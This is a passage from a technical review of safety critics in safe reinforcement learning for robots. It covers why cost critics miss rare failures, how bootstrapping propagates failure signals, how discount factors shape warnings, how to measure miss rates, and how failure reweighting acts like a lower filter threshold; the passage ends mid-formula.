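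The example assumes that the cost prediction stays at zero. Normally, an agent that keeps choosing the unsafe action fills its buffer with violations, so they soon stop being rare. The failure is permanent only if the data are fixed or the network cannot distinguish the actions. Otherwise it lasts until the critic has trained on enough violations, which can happen quickly. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's tasks, a simulated four-legged robot stayed below its speed limit for the first 400,000 steps, so every recorded cost was zero. When the robot began to break the limit, the predicted cost rose along with the real one.

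However, speed violations come in long runs, while a lost soldier is a single event. The cost model is trained without any correction for such rare events, by plain regression with a smooth L1 loss, which is squared error for small deviations and absolute error for large ones. This loss has the same weight as the reward and observation losses, and positive costs get no extra weight. The absolute error could pull predictions of large, rare costs towards zero, though the small average error in the StarCraft task suggests that the effect there was slight.

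Shmueli and Shperberg say they have not measured the model's recall on the StarCraft task. The small average error does not show how high recall is. The real cost averaged about 0.083 per step, so a model that predicted 0.083 at every step would have no average error but would never single out a loss.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the model could distinguish some costlier actions from safer ones. With the penalty weight fixed at 1, the agent's average cost per battle was 1.75, compared with 5.28 for an agent that ignored cost, and it won 97% of battles rather than 63%. A model that predicted the same cost for every action could not have produced this improvement. The model may still have missed many individual losses.

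### When critics are too cautious instead

Srinivasan and colleagues saw the opposite error. Early in training, SQRL's critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected most of the safe ones. They therefore computed the critic's training targets using the next action from the unrestricted policy, although their theory calls for the restricted one.

They also trained the critic on a smaller buffer of recent runs. On a simulated four-legged robot, this led to much higher reward when the robot later had to walk faster, and they credit the gain to a less pessimistic critic. In another task, in which a robotic hand rotates a cube, some caution remained to the end. The hand dropped the cube less often than one trained without a safety critic, but it was also worse at the task.

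This is consistent with the case for underestimation, because failures were not rare at that stage. If an untrained policy makes one careful move and then several reckless ones, the data contain a careful move followed by a failure. A critic trained while the corridor robot still coasts towards the wall correctly predicts a high risk, but the same estimate is far too high once the robot has learned to brake. Conversely, a critic trained on a careful driver underestimates the risk when evaluating a reckless one.

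The network's initial outputs can make the critic more cautious early in training. A network that outputs probabilities often starts near 0.5 for every input, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would block everything until training lowers the estimates.

The critic is most likely to overestimate cost early in training, or when people have crashed the robot on purpose to collect data. The overestimates can persist if the safety filter blocks the actions whose outcomes would correct them. The critic is more likely to underestimate cost later, once failures are few, old ones have left the replay buffer, and the policy has had time to shift toward actions the critic wrongly rates as safe. Underestimation is also likely from the start with a fixed data set that has few examples of some dangers.

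The same critic can overestimate the risk of one hazard and underestimate the risk of another. Suppose the corridor robot hit the end wall hundreds of times in its first week, and a side door opens into its path about once a month. The critic may make the robot brake much too early for the wall and fail to brake for the door.

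## How does a rare failure signal spread back to earlier states?

Unlike a spam filter, which learns from messages people have already marked as spam or harmless, a cost critic has labels only for the violations themselves. Suppose the corridor robot coasts towards the wall at 4 metres per second and records its state every 0.05 seconds, at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 metres from the wall and then on contact. The first four states have zero cost, even though it is already too late to brake. Unless someone labels every state within a fixed number of steps of a crash as unsafe, the critic can only learn that these states are dangerous by bootstrapping from its own estimate for the next state.

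### A chain of five states

Let all estimates start at zero and the discount factor be 0.9. In each round, the critic updates all five estimates at once, using the estimates from the round before:

| Round | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

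In the first round, four of the five training targets are zero, so the critic trains on four states as if they were safe, although a crash is already unavoidable in each. The last chance to prevent the crash comes earlier, at 0.9 metres, where the robot can stop if it brakes at once but not if it coasts for another twentieth of a second. The critic's estimate for coasting there stays at zero until the sixth round.

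Training on random batches takes much longer. If the replay buffer contains one such crash per 10,000 transitions, a given stage of the crash appears in about one in 39 batches of 256. The stages also have to be drawn in the right order, because the 0.1-metre record can't raise the critic's cost estimate until the estimate for contact has risen. It therefore takes about 39 batches to draw a contact record, another 39 to draw a 0.1-metre record, and so on. The signal reaches the 0.7-metre state after about 200 batches and the decision at 0.9 metres after about 230.

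Even if every batch contained all four earlier stages and only contact records were rare, all four estimates would stay at zero for the first 39 batches on average. After that, they would catch up within four more. (Giving the contact records more weight shortens the wait but can also inflate the targets.)

Real critics are slower still, because each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target, and the targets come from a delayed copy of the critic. In the block-lifting tasks of Thananjeyan and colleagues, each update moves this copy 0.02% of the way towards the critic. If the estimates started at zero and the critic always matched its targets exactly, then after the 10,000 pretraining updates the estimate one step before a violation would have reached 86% of its final value, but the estimate four steps before it would have reached only 14%. These figures only illustrate the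 delay, because a real network does not start at exactly zero.

### Averaging over whole episodes

Monte Carlo estimation avoids this relay by waiting until each run ends and using the outcome as the label for every state in it. A single crash then provides labels for all five states, which can be updated in any order.

Its weakness is that it needs complete runs that contain the failure. Suppose a crash requires five mishaps in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and the robot returns to safety if any of them doesn't happen. The risk at the start is 1 in 100,000, so a designer would expect one crash per 100,000 runs. Estimating the risk with a typical error of 21% would take about 2.2 million runs.

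Bootstrapping can combine pieces of different runs, none of which has to end in a crash. If 1,000 steps are recorded from each of the five stages, about 100 per stage lead to the next mishap. These 5,000 steps are enough to estimate the probability of each mishap to within about 9%, and the product of the five probabilities to within about 21%. But the designer must collect 1,000 steps from the last stage, which only one ordinary run in 10,000 reaches.

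### Cheng and Weare's theorem

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general version of this advantage. Temporal difference learning is the usual name for learning by bootstrapping. They consider a system that moves at random between $n$ states until it leaves a given set. In their self-driving car example, the set contains every state in which the car has not crashed. One quantity they estimate is $u(i)$, the probability that a run from state $i$ ends in a particular way, such as in failure rather than a safe finish.

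Least-squares temporal difference learning counts how often each state leads to each other state, puts these frequencies into the Bellman equation, and solves for all the values together. A failure label therefore does not have to move back one state per round to affect the values of earlier states.

Here, accuracy is measured relative to the true value. If the true risk $u(i)$ is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but a relative error of 100%. To keep the relative error fixed, Monte Carlo estimation often needs a number of runs proportional to $1/u(i)$, which is impractical when $u(i)$ is very small.

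Let $M$ be the number of recorded steps, and $\sigma_i^2/M$ the approximate variance of the estimate when $M$ is large. For records of a single step, the bound is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{u(i)^2} \;\le\; \sum_{k}\sum_{\ell \ne k} \frac{S(k,\ell)}{\mu(k)\,Q(k,\ell)^2} .$$

Here $k$ ranges over the states in which the run is still going, and $\ell$ over all states. $S(k,\ell)$ is the probability of moving from $k$ to $\ell$ in one step, and $\mu(k)$ is the probability that a record starts in $k$. $Q(k,\ell)$ is the probability of reaching $\ell$ from $k$ by any route before returning to $k$ or ending the run elsewhere. The sum is small if the data cover every state and most states are easy to reach from their neighbours. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) emphasises that the bound does not depend on how long the system takes to produce the rare event.

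A second theorem shows how the required data grow with $n$. It makes three assumptions:

- Every state is the starting point of at least a share $\alpha/n$ of the records.
- Steps with a probability of at least $c$ are enough to connect all the states.
- A jump between states that are $d$ such steps apart has a probability of at most $Ce^{-\beta d^2}$.

The constants $\alpha$, $c$, $C$ and $\beta$ must not depend on $n$. The relative variance is then at most

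$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\, e^{(\log c)^2/\beta}\, n^3 .$$

For two states $d$ steps apart, $Q$ is at least $c^d$. $Q^2$ may therefore shrink exponentially with distance, but the probability of a direct jump shrinks faster, so the ratio of that probability to $Q^2$ never exceeds a constant. There are about $n^2$ pairs of states, and dividing by $\mu(k)$ adds a factor of up to $n/\alpha$. Doubling the number of states thus multiplies the required data by at most eight. For Monte Carlo estimation, both the relative variance and the length of a run can grow exponentially with $n$.

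Cheng and Weare tested this on rows of $n = 20$, 40 and 80 states in which the system can move only to a neighbouring state and lingers in three regions. As $n$ increased, the relative variance of the bootstrapped estimates grew more slowly than $n^3$, while that of the Monte Carlo estimates grew exponentially. Polynomial growth can still require a lot of data. The 80-state test used $10n^3$ records, or 5.12 million.

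These records started evenly across the states. When Cheng and Weare instead drew starting states in proportion to how much time the system naturally spends in them, the variance of the bootstrapped estimates also grew exponentially. With 80 states, the equations usually had no solution. A replay buffer is closer to this second case because it contains the states that the policy tends to visit. So bootstrapping can make up for a shortage of complete failures, but it still needs data from the states that lead up to them.

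### From finite chains to neural networks

The theorem covers a fixed system with a finite number of states, but a robot's policy changes during training. The number of states can also be very large. Six measurements with ten levels each give a million states, which makes $n^3$ equal to $10^18$. A neural network does not need to list every state because it shares weights between them, but this sharing causes errors that the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not cover gradual updates, which Cheng and Weare note converge very slowly when the rare event takes a long time to occur.

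Before the theorem appeared, chemists were already using neural networks to estimate how likely a molecule is to reach a new shape before returning to its old one, which is the same kind of probability. Weare and Dinner describe a 2023 method that trains a network on its own output at the end of a short simulation, much as a cost critic is trained. For a small peptide, 6,910 simulations of 20 nanoseconds gave estimates that agreed closely with those from 20 simulations of 5 microseconds. The basic method converged slowly, but a version that also learns the slowest-fading patterns of error converged orders of magnitude faster. This is good evidence that networks can bootstrap rare probabilities from short records, but there is no guarantee that they will, because Weare and Dinner still present the 2024 bound as a result for finite state spaces.

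Two newer methods use the current estimate to steer simulations towards the rare event and then learn from the results. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) does this for systems as large as a folding mini-protein with thousands of atoms, and its training runs don't have to reach the event. *Pharos* (2026) keeps the steered simulations in a replay buffer and reuses them. Steering a simulated molecule into a rare event is harmless, but a safety filter steers a robot away from failure and so removes the kind of data that these methods add.

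### What the discount factor changes

Cheng and Weare use no discount and say that discounting makes the problem easier. With a discount factor of 0.8, the largest error shrinks by at least a fifth in each full round of updates, so about ten rounds remove 90% of it. With a factor of 0.99, the same reduction can take about 230 rounds.

But a low discount factor also makes distant danger fade: as in SQRL, a filter misses a certain crash $k$ steps away if $\gamma^k$ is below its threshold. The settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose give between two and six steps of warning when the recovery policy is a learned network:

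| Task | Discount factor | Threshold | Steps of warning before a certain crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Physical robot arm | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |

With the Maze settings, a perfect critic would first flag the robot coasting in the corridor at 0.3 metres, when the crash is already certain. The Navigation 1 settings would move that first warning to 0.9 metres, just in time. If the robot recorded its state twice as often, the same settings would give half as many seconds of warning.

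The signal from an uncertain crash falls below the filter's threshold in fewer steps than that from a certain one. With the Maze settings, a 50% chance of a crash two steps away has a value of 0.125, so the filter allows the action.

A high discount factor causes the opposite problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their pretrained critics for the navigation tasks at several discount factors. As the factor increased, estimated risk rose more gradually towards the obstacles. At the highest values, it spread so far that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. The plots don't include error rates. A simple explanation for the spread is that the pretraining data came from agents driving into obstacles, so almost every state led to a crash sooner or later. With a factor of 0.99, a state 5 steps before a crash gets a risk value of 0.95, and one 50 steps before still gets 0.61. With a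 factor of 0.8, the values are 0.33 and almost zero.

The blur therefore comes partly from the data. For a policy that brakes whenever it still can, a discount factor close to 1 would give a sharp boundary, with values near 1 where a crash is unavoidable and near 0 elsewhere. Bootstrapping errors also build up more at high discount factors. If every target is too high by 0.01, the errors can add up to 0.05 at a factor of 0.8 but to 1 at 0.99.

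### Making the labels dense

Some methods spread the failure label over earlier steps before the critic trains on it. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* starts from recorded runs that stop at the first unsafe step. It trains a network that processes a run step by step and predicts the run's total cost, which is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. Each step's new cost is the change in the prediction at that step. Any difference between the final prediction and the true total is added to the last step's cost.

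Suppose the predictions for the corridor robot's five records are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The new costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Each run's total cost stays the same, so the paper can prove that the same policies meet the cost limit as before. This proof holds even if the network's predictions are useless, so it does not show that the new costs help the critic. The proof also leaves out discounting, under which a cost counts for more if it moves to an earlier step.

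A filter that used the new costs would underestimate the danger just before a crash. At 0.1 metres the crash is certain, but only 0.4 of the cost is still to come. If the network had already predicted 1 at 0.7 metres, no cost would remain for the later states, and a critic that adds up future costs would rate them as safe. The method uses the costs as a penalty during training, where the total for the run matters more. Its critic did not show this problem in the highway simulator, where predicted cost rose as the car approached other vehicles.

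The experiments used 5,000 recorded runs for each of two simulated tasks, driving on a highway and moving a robot arm around a spherical hazard. The paper reports a roughly fivefold reduction in violation rates, with no statistically significant loss of reward. It measures how often the final policy violates the constraint, but not how many dangers the critic misses. The lower violation rates could come from a critic that misses fewer dangers, but they could also come from one that raises more false alarms.

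*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses a network to estimate the probability that a run has not yet broken an unknown limit. The estimate is a product of one factor per step, whereas the highway method uses a sum. Each step's cost is minus the logarithm of its factor, so a run's costs add up to minus the logarithm of its estimated probability. For example, a step that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 has a factor of 0.5 and a cost of about 0.69. To make at least 90% of runs acceptable, the method keeps the average total cost below $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. This works only if the network's probabilities are accurate.

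Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, in which a run became unacceptable once its accumulated cost exceeded 25. The network received a yes-or-no label every 20 steps in eight tasks and every 5 steps in the other four, but was not given the costs or the limit. The final average cost per run was between 11.3 and 24.7 across the 12 tasks. With a simpler network that directly estimated the costs and the limit, the average exceeded 25 in seven tasks.

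Sparser labels gave mixed results. With 5,000 runs, each labelled only once, at the end, the average cost was 16.6 and 6.2 in two tasks but 26.6 and 50.8 in two others. The learned costs also tend to peak close to when a run crosses the limit, so the critic still has to propagate the cost signal back to earlier decisions by bootstrapping.

Low and colleagues report the cost per run, which can average less than 25 even if some runs exceed 25. They don't report a false-negative rate. The closest figure is the network's accuracy on labels it had not trained on, which was 89% to 97% before policy training began. If violations were rare among those labels, the network could have missed many of them and still reached that accuracy.

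## How often do trained critics miss dangers, and how can this be measured?

Most papers on cost critics report how often the final policy violates the constraint, but not how many dangers the critic missed. Keswani and colleagues report both. They ran their trained policies on five DSRL tasks and checked at every step whether the critic had rated the executed action as feasible. (Their method's name, FOCAL, stands for Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning and has nothing to do with focal loss.)

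They assigned the labels in hindsight. A step is unsafe if the robot incurs any cost at that step or later in the episode, and safe otherwise. What the paper calls the false-positive rate is the false-negative rate in this table:

| Task | Steps | False-negative rate | False-alarm rate | "Feasible" ratings followed by a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.6% |
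| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 10.3% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 3.0% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 0% |
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 0% |

In the three tasks with violations, the critic missed between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe steps and raised false alarms on 22% to 32% of the safe steps. A stricter cut-off would catch more unsafe steps but also raise more false alarms.

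These rates measure how well the critic works as a filter, not how accurately it rates arbitrary actions. The robot executes an action the critic rates as infeasible only if the critic rejects all 16 candidates. A single wrong approval can therefore cause a miss. A false alarm means the critic rejected every candidate at a step that turned out to be safe.

The results don't show that rarity caused the misses. DSRL data can contain many violations, and Keswani and colleagues drew their training batches uniformly and did not train a rebalanced critic for comparison. Their method also takes the higher of two hazard estimates, a mildly pessimistic choice, so a single critic might have missed more.

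### Labels that depend on later actions

Suppose the corridor robot coasts towards the wall at 4 metres per second and records its state every tenth of a second, at 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 metres from the wall and then on contact. Coasting for one more step is safe in the first five records, because the robot can still stop afterwards, but it is unsafe at 1.0 metres. Suppose also that the critic rates coasting as safe in the first six records and unsafe in the last three.

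The critic made one mistake, at 1.0 metres. Judged by whether braking could still work, four records were unsafe and the critic missed one of them, or 25%. But hindsight labels mark all nine records as unsafe, so the critic appears to have missed six, or 67%.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates reflect both the critic and the policy's later actions. Their critic estimates what the best available actions could achieve, so some of its misses may be correct ratings followed by bad driving, and the false-negative rates in the table are probably too high. The false-alarm rates don't have this problem, because if the robot stayed safe, staying safe was possible. The exception is an episode that ended just before a violation.

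The measured miss rate can depend heavily on how states are labelled as unsafe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) evaluates DeepReach, an existing method for learning reachability values, on a simulated quadrotor among spherical obstacles. Only 0.7% of the states that DeepReach rated as safe lay outside the reference safe set. But when the quadrotor flew with DeepReach's own policy, it collided from 13% of the states rated as safe, and this second rate is the relevant one for a designer who plans to use that policy.

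Hindsight labels can also make correct alarms look false when a critic estimates a probability. If an action leads to a crash 10% of the time, a filter with a threshold of 0.05 is right to block it, even though nine out of ten such actions would not have led to a crash. A fairer test is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among actions with an estimated risk near 10%, about 10% should end in a violation.

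### Outcomes that the filter hides

Test records, like training data, don't show what blocked actions would have caused, so a block that prevented harm looks like a false alarm. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, compare this to a problem in medicine, where doctors treat the patients at highest risk and, if the treatment works, the records can make those patients look as if they were never in danger.

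Researchers can rerun the same situation in a simulator with the filter switched off. Chen and Nan did this for whole episodes to test a guardrail that combines a critic, small corrections to risky actions and a recovery policy. When a robot arm had to reach past an obstacle, the unprotected policy collided in 70 of 100 episodes, while the protected one, starting from the same random seeds, never collided. When the arm had to carry an object over a wall, the guardrail reduced collisions from 141 of 150 episodes to 20. It therefore failed in at most 14% of the episodes in which the unprotected policy collided.

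These are failure rates for the whole guardrail. The critic could miss a danger at one step and detect it at the next, or detect a danger that the recovery policy could not avoid. To test the critic alone, one could save the simulator's state at each decision, execute the action the critic evaluated, and let the best available controller try to avoid a violation.

### Splitting the blame between critic and recovery policy

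Back in 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a simpler method. For each violation, they checked whether the recovery policy was already in control. If it was, the critic had raised an alarm but the robot still failed. If it was not, the critic had rated the action as safe. They tested two kinds of recovery, a learned network and a planner that uses a learned model of the robot's motion:

| Task | Violations during recovery, learned network | Violations during recovery, planner |
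|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot arm, seen through images | 0% | not tested |

On the physical robot, the recovery policy was inactive in every violation, which suggests that the critic missed the danger. In nearly every Object Extraction violation, the critic flagged the danger but the robot still toppled a block.

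The critic may have caused more of the violations than these figures suggest, because Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute a violation to the recovery policy even when the critic flagged the danger too late. With their Maze settings, even a perfect critic flags an inevitable crash only two steps before it happens, so some of the violations attributed to the recovery policy may have been unavoidable by the time recovery began.

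The figures also don't give a false-negative rate, because they leave out the dangers that the robot escaped. Suppose the critic detects 90 of 100 dangers, the recovery policy resolves all 90, and the other 10 end in a crash. The recovery policy would have been active in none of the crashes, as happened on the physical robot, but the critic's false-negative rate would be only 10%.

We can learn even less about the critic from a count of failures alone. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) replaced their own critic, which simulates the next few steps, with the type used in Recovery RL. They tested both in a task where a simulated robot must knock a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds. Over a million steps of training, 879 episodes failed with their own critic and 1,687 with the replacement. The recovery policy was the same, so the critic probably caused the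 difference. But their own critic might have missed fewer dangers, flagged them earlier, or intervened more often.

### Failure predictors for other robots

Papers on failure predictors, which warn when a robot is failing or about to fail, report recall more often. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a predictor that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and its choice of actions is erratic. Its recall was 91%, so it missed 9% of failures. Raising an alarm when either sign appears catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but causes many more false alarms.

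*RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 11 of 12 failures in a simulated sorting task and 15 of 18 in a packing task on a real robot, which gives false-negative rates of 8% and 17%.

These numbers look better than those of Keswani and colleagues, but the detection task is often easier. Many of the failures are failed attempts at a job rather than accidents, and an alarm may count as correct even if it comes after the failure has started. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures in one comparison, with 3% false alarms, but half of its alarms came 10 or more steps after the failure had begun. If a cost critic raised an alarm 10 steps after the corridor robot's last chance to brake, it would have missed the danger.

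Timing also affects comparisons between critics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* compares its critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor, on only the last five steps, because SafeFall predicts less far ahead. This is fair to SafeFall, but it doesn't test whether either one warns before those steps.

### Rates with different denominators

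Many papers report a "false-safe rate", which often has a different denominator from the false-negative rate, despite the similar name. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines it as the share of states rated safe from which the robot later leaves the permitted region. The false-negative rate divides by the number of unsafe states.

The false-safe rate and the false-negative rate can differ greatly when danger is rare. In the example with 10,000 state–action pairs, the imperfect detector caught 80 of 100 dangers. It rated 9,623 pairs as safe, and 20 of them were unsafe. Its false-safe rate is therefore 20/9,623, or 0.2%, but its false-negative rate is 20/100, or 20%. Readers can convert the false-safe rate to the false-negative rate by multiplying it by the number of cases rated safe and dividing by the number of unsafe cases, but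 only if the paper reports both counts or the rates that imply them.

The same navigation paper draws about half of its test states from the predicted safe set and half from outside it. This makes the estimates more precise when the predicted safe set is small, but calculating a rate for the whole state space requires weighting each half by the true size of the region it came from. The paper also warns that few of the states rated unsafe may turn out to be safe simply because the robot's own policy fails from most of the states rated unsafe.

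### An overall rate can hide the boundary

Suppose we test the corridor robot's critic on 10,000 unsafe states, 500 of them within 10 centimetres of the constraint boundary. The critic misses 300 of these 500 and none of the others. Its overall false-negative rate is 3%, but near the boundary it is 60%. If a careful policy only takes the robot slightly past the boundary, the critic will miss most of the unsafe states the robot enters.

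The quadrotor paper shows the same pattern. In regions without obstacles, its method rated no unsafe states as safe in a million samples. When flights started within half a metre of an obstacle, from states the method rated as safe, 0.3% to 0.5% ended in a collision, compared with 1.1% to 2.0% for a competing method.

In *Contract2Reach* (2026), the method with the lower overall false-safe rate was worse at finding the boundary. MPC-DeepReach failed to find the boundary on some slices through a 40-dimensional state space, but these slices occupy so little of the space that its overall rate hardly changed. Contract2Reach placed a boundary on every slice but had a higher overall rate. On another system, the original DeepReach rated nearly the entire state space as safe, much like the useless critic with 99% accuracy.

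Learned boundaries don't always err in this direction. In the main example of *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the learning-based methods found conservative approximations of the true safe set and worked well as filters. But reachability methods of this kind typically use a known model of the system and can sample any state. A critic that learns from a robot's own rare crashes has neither advantage, so those methods' error rates are a poor guide to its performance.

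### How many unsafe cases are enough?

If a critic has a false-negative rate of $p$, the probability that it misses none of $n$ independent unsafe cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. After 100 unsafe cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 unsafe cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For Chen and Nan's 70 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4%.

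Here $n$ counts unsafe cases, not steps. A policy that fails once in 20 episodes needs 6,000 episodes to produce 300 failures. The false-negative rate is undefined in AntVelocity, despite 20,000 recorded steps, because the policy never failed.

Keswani and colleagues report one check for AntVelocity that needs no violations. If their separate network for rating states rates a state as infeasible even under its best recorded actions, the critic should not rate any recorded action in that state as feasible. The critic's ratings contradicted the other network's in this way in fewer than 5% of training examples. However, two networks trained on the same data can make the same errors.

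A better test uses recorded crashes that the critic did not train on, or places a simulated robot in unsafe states. The designer then chooses the mix of cases, and should report the miss rate separately for different distances from the boundary.

Some papers require much more confidence than 95%. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) verifies that at least 99.9% of a learned safe set is safe, and allows only a $10^{-16}$ probability that this conclusion is wrong. Replacing 0.05 with $10^{-16}$ in the formula changes the 3 to about 37, so the test would need roughly 37,000 sampled states without a failure, which is easy in a simulator. But the guarantee again covers only the states rated safe. If 1% of all states are unsafe, almost a tenth of the unsafe states could lie inside a set that is 99.9% safe.

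When a test includes only a few failures, the estimated miss rate is highly uncertain, even if the critic misses some of them. RoboMonitor missed one of 12 failures, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 38% for its miss rate. Its three misses in 18 give an interval of 4% to 41%.

More recordings of failures may not help if each one is too short. On a physical robot, the detector based on internal features had at most 14 failures per task to learn from. Its best score was 0.84 (interval 0.64 to 1.00), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To test whether the small number of attempts was the cause, the researchers cut their simulated data to the same size. Scores in simulation stayed between 0.86 and 1.00, while comparable detectors on the robot reached only 0.60 and 0.70. The researchers attribute the lower scores on the robot to the operator stopping failing attempts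 early, which left only about two seconds of failure in each recording.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but steps from the same episode are not. The published rates imply that about 540 of the 4,000 steps in DroneRun were unsafe and that the critic missed about 140 of them. If all 540 were independent, the 95% interval would run from 22% to 29%. But one late violation makes every earlier step in its episode unsafe. With 20 episodes of 200 steps, the 540 steps could come from as few as three episodes, and the true uncertainty would then be far larger. Resampling whole episodes instead of single steps gives an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

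A precise error rate for one trained critic may be a poor estimate for the next one, even if the method is the same, because training runs differ. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, one pretrained safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs of further training, while the worst policy led to more than 25.

### Low cost does not show that the critic is accurate

Keswani and colleagues' policies stayed within the cost limit in every task, including the three in which the critic missed 12% to 26% of unsafe steps. In AntCircle, for example, the policy's average cost per episode was about 3.8, below the limit of 5.

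A policy can also be safe without any help from the filter. In one test, Keswani and colleagues varied the number of actions that the policy proposes at each step. When it proposes only one, the robot executes that action whatever its rating. The average cost with one proposal was still zero in three of the five tasks, so a filter that approved everything would have done equally well there, although the critic had already helped to shape the policy during training. The filter did help in Hopper, where going from one proposal to 16 reduced the cost from 40% of the limit to zero.

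An average cost of zero in one set of episodes may not recur in another. The paper's main comparison lists an average cost of 0.00 for CarCircle, but the same backward calculation gives about 970 unsafe steps in the critic's test. At 300 steps per episode, at least four of the 20 episodes must contain violations. The two results probably come from different evaluation runs.

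## What happens when failures get more weight or are replayed more often?

The simplest response to a shortage of failures is to make each recorded failure count for more in training. Reweighting multiplies the loss on unsafe examples by a factor $w$, while oversampling draws them into the training batches $w$ times as often. Either can make a critic miss fewer dangers, but lowering the filter threshold often does the same without retraining. In a critic that bootstraps, the extra weight can also distort the estimates in ways that changing the threshold can't correct.

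### One correction in two forms

Each training example pushes the network's parameters in some direction, which is its gradient. Call the gradient of example $i$ $g_i$, and suppose the data contain $N_s$ safe examples and $N_u$ unsafe ones. With reweighting, the average update is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_s+N_u}\Big(\sum_{\text{safe}} g_i + w\sum_{\text{unsafe}} g_i\Big),$$

and with oversampling it is proportional to

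$$\frac{1}{N_s+wN_u}\Big(\sum_{\text{safe}} g_i + w\sum_{\text{unsafe}} g_i\Big).$$

Weighting unsafe examples by $w$ and replaying them $w$ times as often give expected updates that differ only by a constant factor. If 1% of the examples are unsafe and $w$ is 10, the reweighted update is 1.09 times as large, and lowering the learning rate slightly removes the difference.

Reweighting and oversampling produce very different individual batches. Suppose 0.01% of the transitions in the replay buffer are violations, and the designer wants violations to make up half of the training signal. Reweighting must then give each violation a weight of about 10,000. In batches of 256, only about one in 39 contains a violation, and that violation counts about 39 times as much as the other 255 transitions together. With oversampling, every batch contains about 128 violations, so training is steadier when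 failures are very rare.

### A weight acts like a lower threshold

Suppose an action leads to a violation with probability $p$, and a classifier outputs $q$. With weight $w$ on the violations, the average cross-entropy is

$$-wp\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

Squared error has the same minimum. The weight multiplies the predicted odds of a violation by $w$. With $w=10$, the classifier outputs 9% for a true risk of 1%, 17% for 2% and 53% for 10%.

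A filter with threshold $t$ blocks the action if $q$ is above $t$, which happens when

$$p>\frac{t}{t+w(1-t)}.$$

For a threshold of 0.15 and a weight of 10, the right-hand side is 0.017. A designer with an accurate unweighted classifier could therefore get the same filter by lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.017. Elkan (2001) worked out this correspondence in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. For the standard methods of the time, he recommended training on the data as they are and choosing the threshold afterwards.

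Giving failures more weight while keeping the old threshold lowers the effective threshold, which alone would reduce missed dangers and increase false alarms. Fewer missed dangers therefore don't show that the weighted critic is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. To show that, a paper would have to compare the weighted and unweighted critics at the same false-alarm rate.

In the corridor robot example, weighting the crashes adds little because the network cannot distinguish the oil patch from the dry floor. With 10 records from the oil and 90 from the dry floor, it estimates a risk of 0.05 for late braking on both surfaces. Giving crashes a weight of 10 raises the estimate to 0.34 on both. A filter with a threshold of 0.15 then blocks late braking on the oil, but also on the dry floor, where it is harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.017 without the weight would have the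 same effect.

Weighting failures more heavily can do more than changing the threshold when the network is too limited to fit every region well, because the network then fits the unsafe examples more closely and the safe ones less closely. Oversampling failures can also speed up training when most batches would otherwise contain none. Neither benefit follows from the formula, so each needs to be tested experimentally.

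### Bootstrapping compounds the inflation

A critic that bootstraps applies the weight again at every step. Suppose each of the next $n$ steps has a violation risk of $p$, and violating transitions have weight $w$. At each step, the critic averages a target of 1, which has weight $wp$, with its own estimate for the next step, which has weight $1-p$. Ignoring the discount, its estimate of the total risk is

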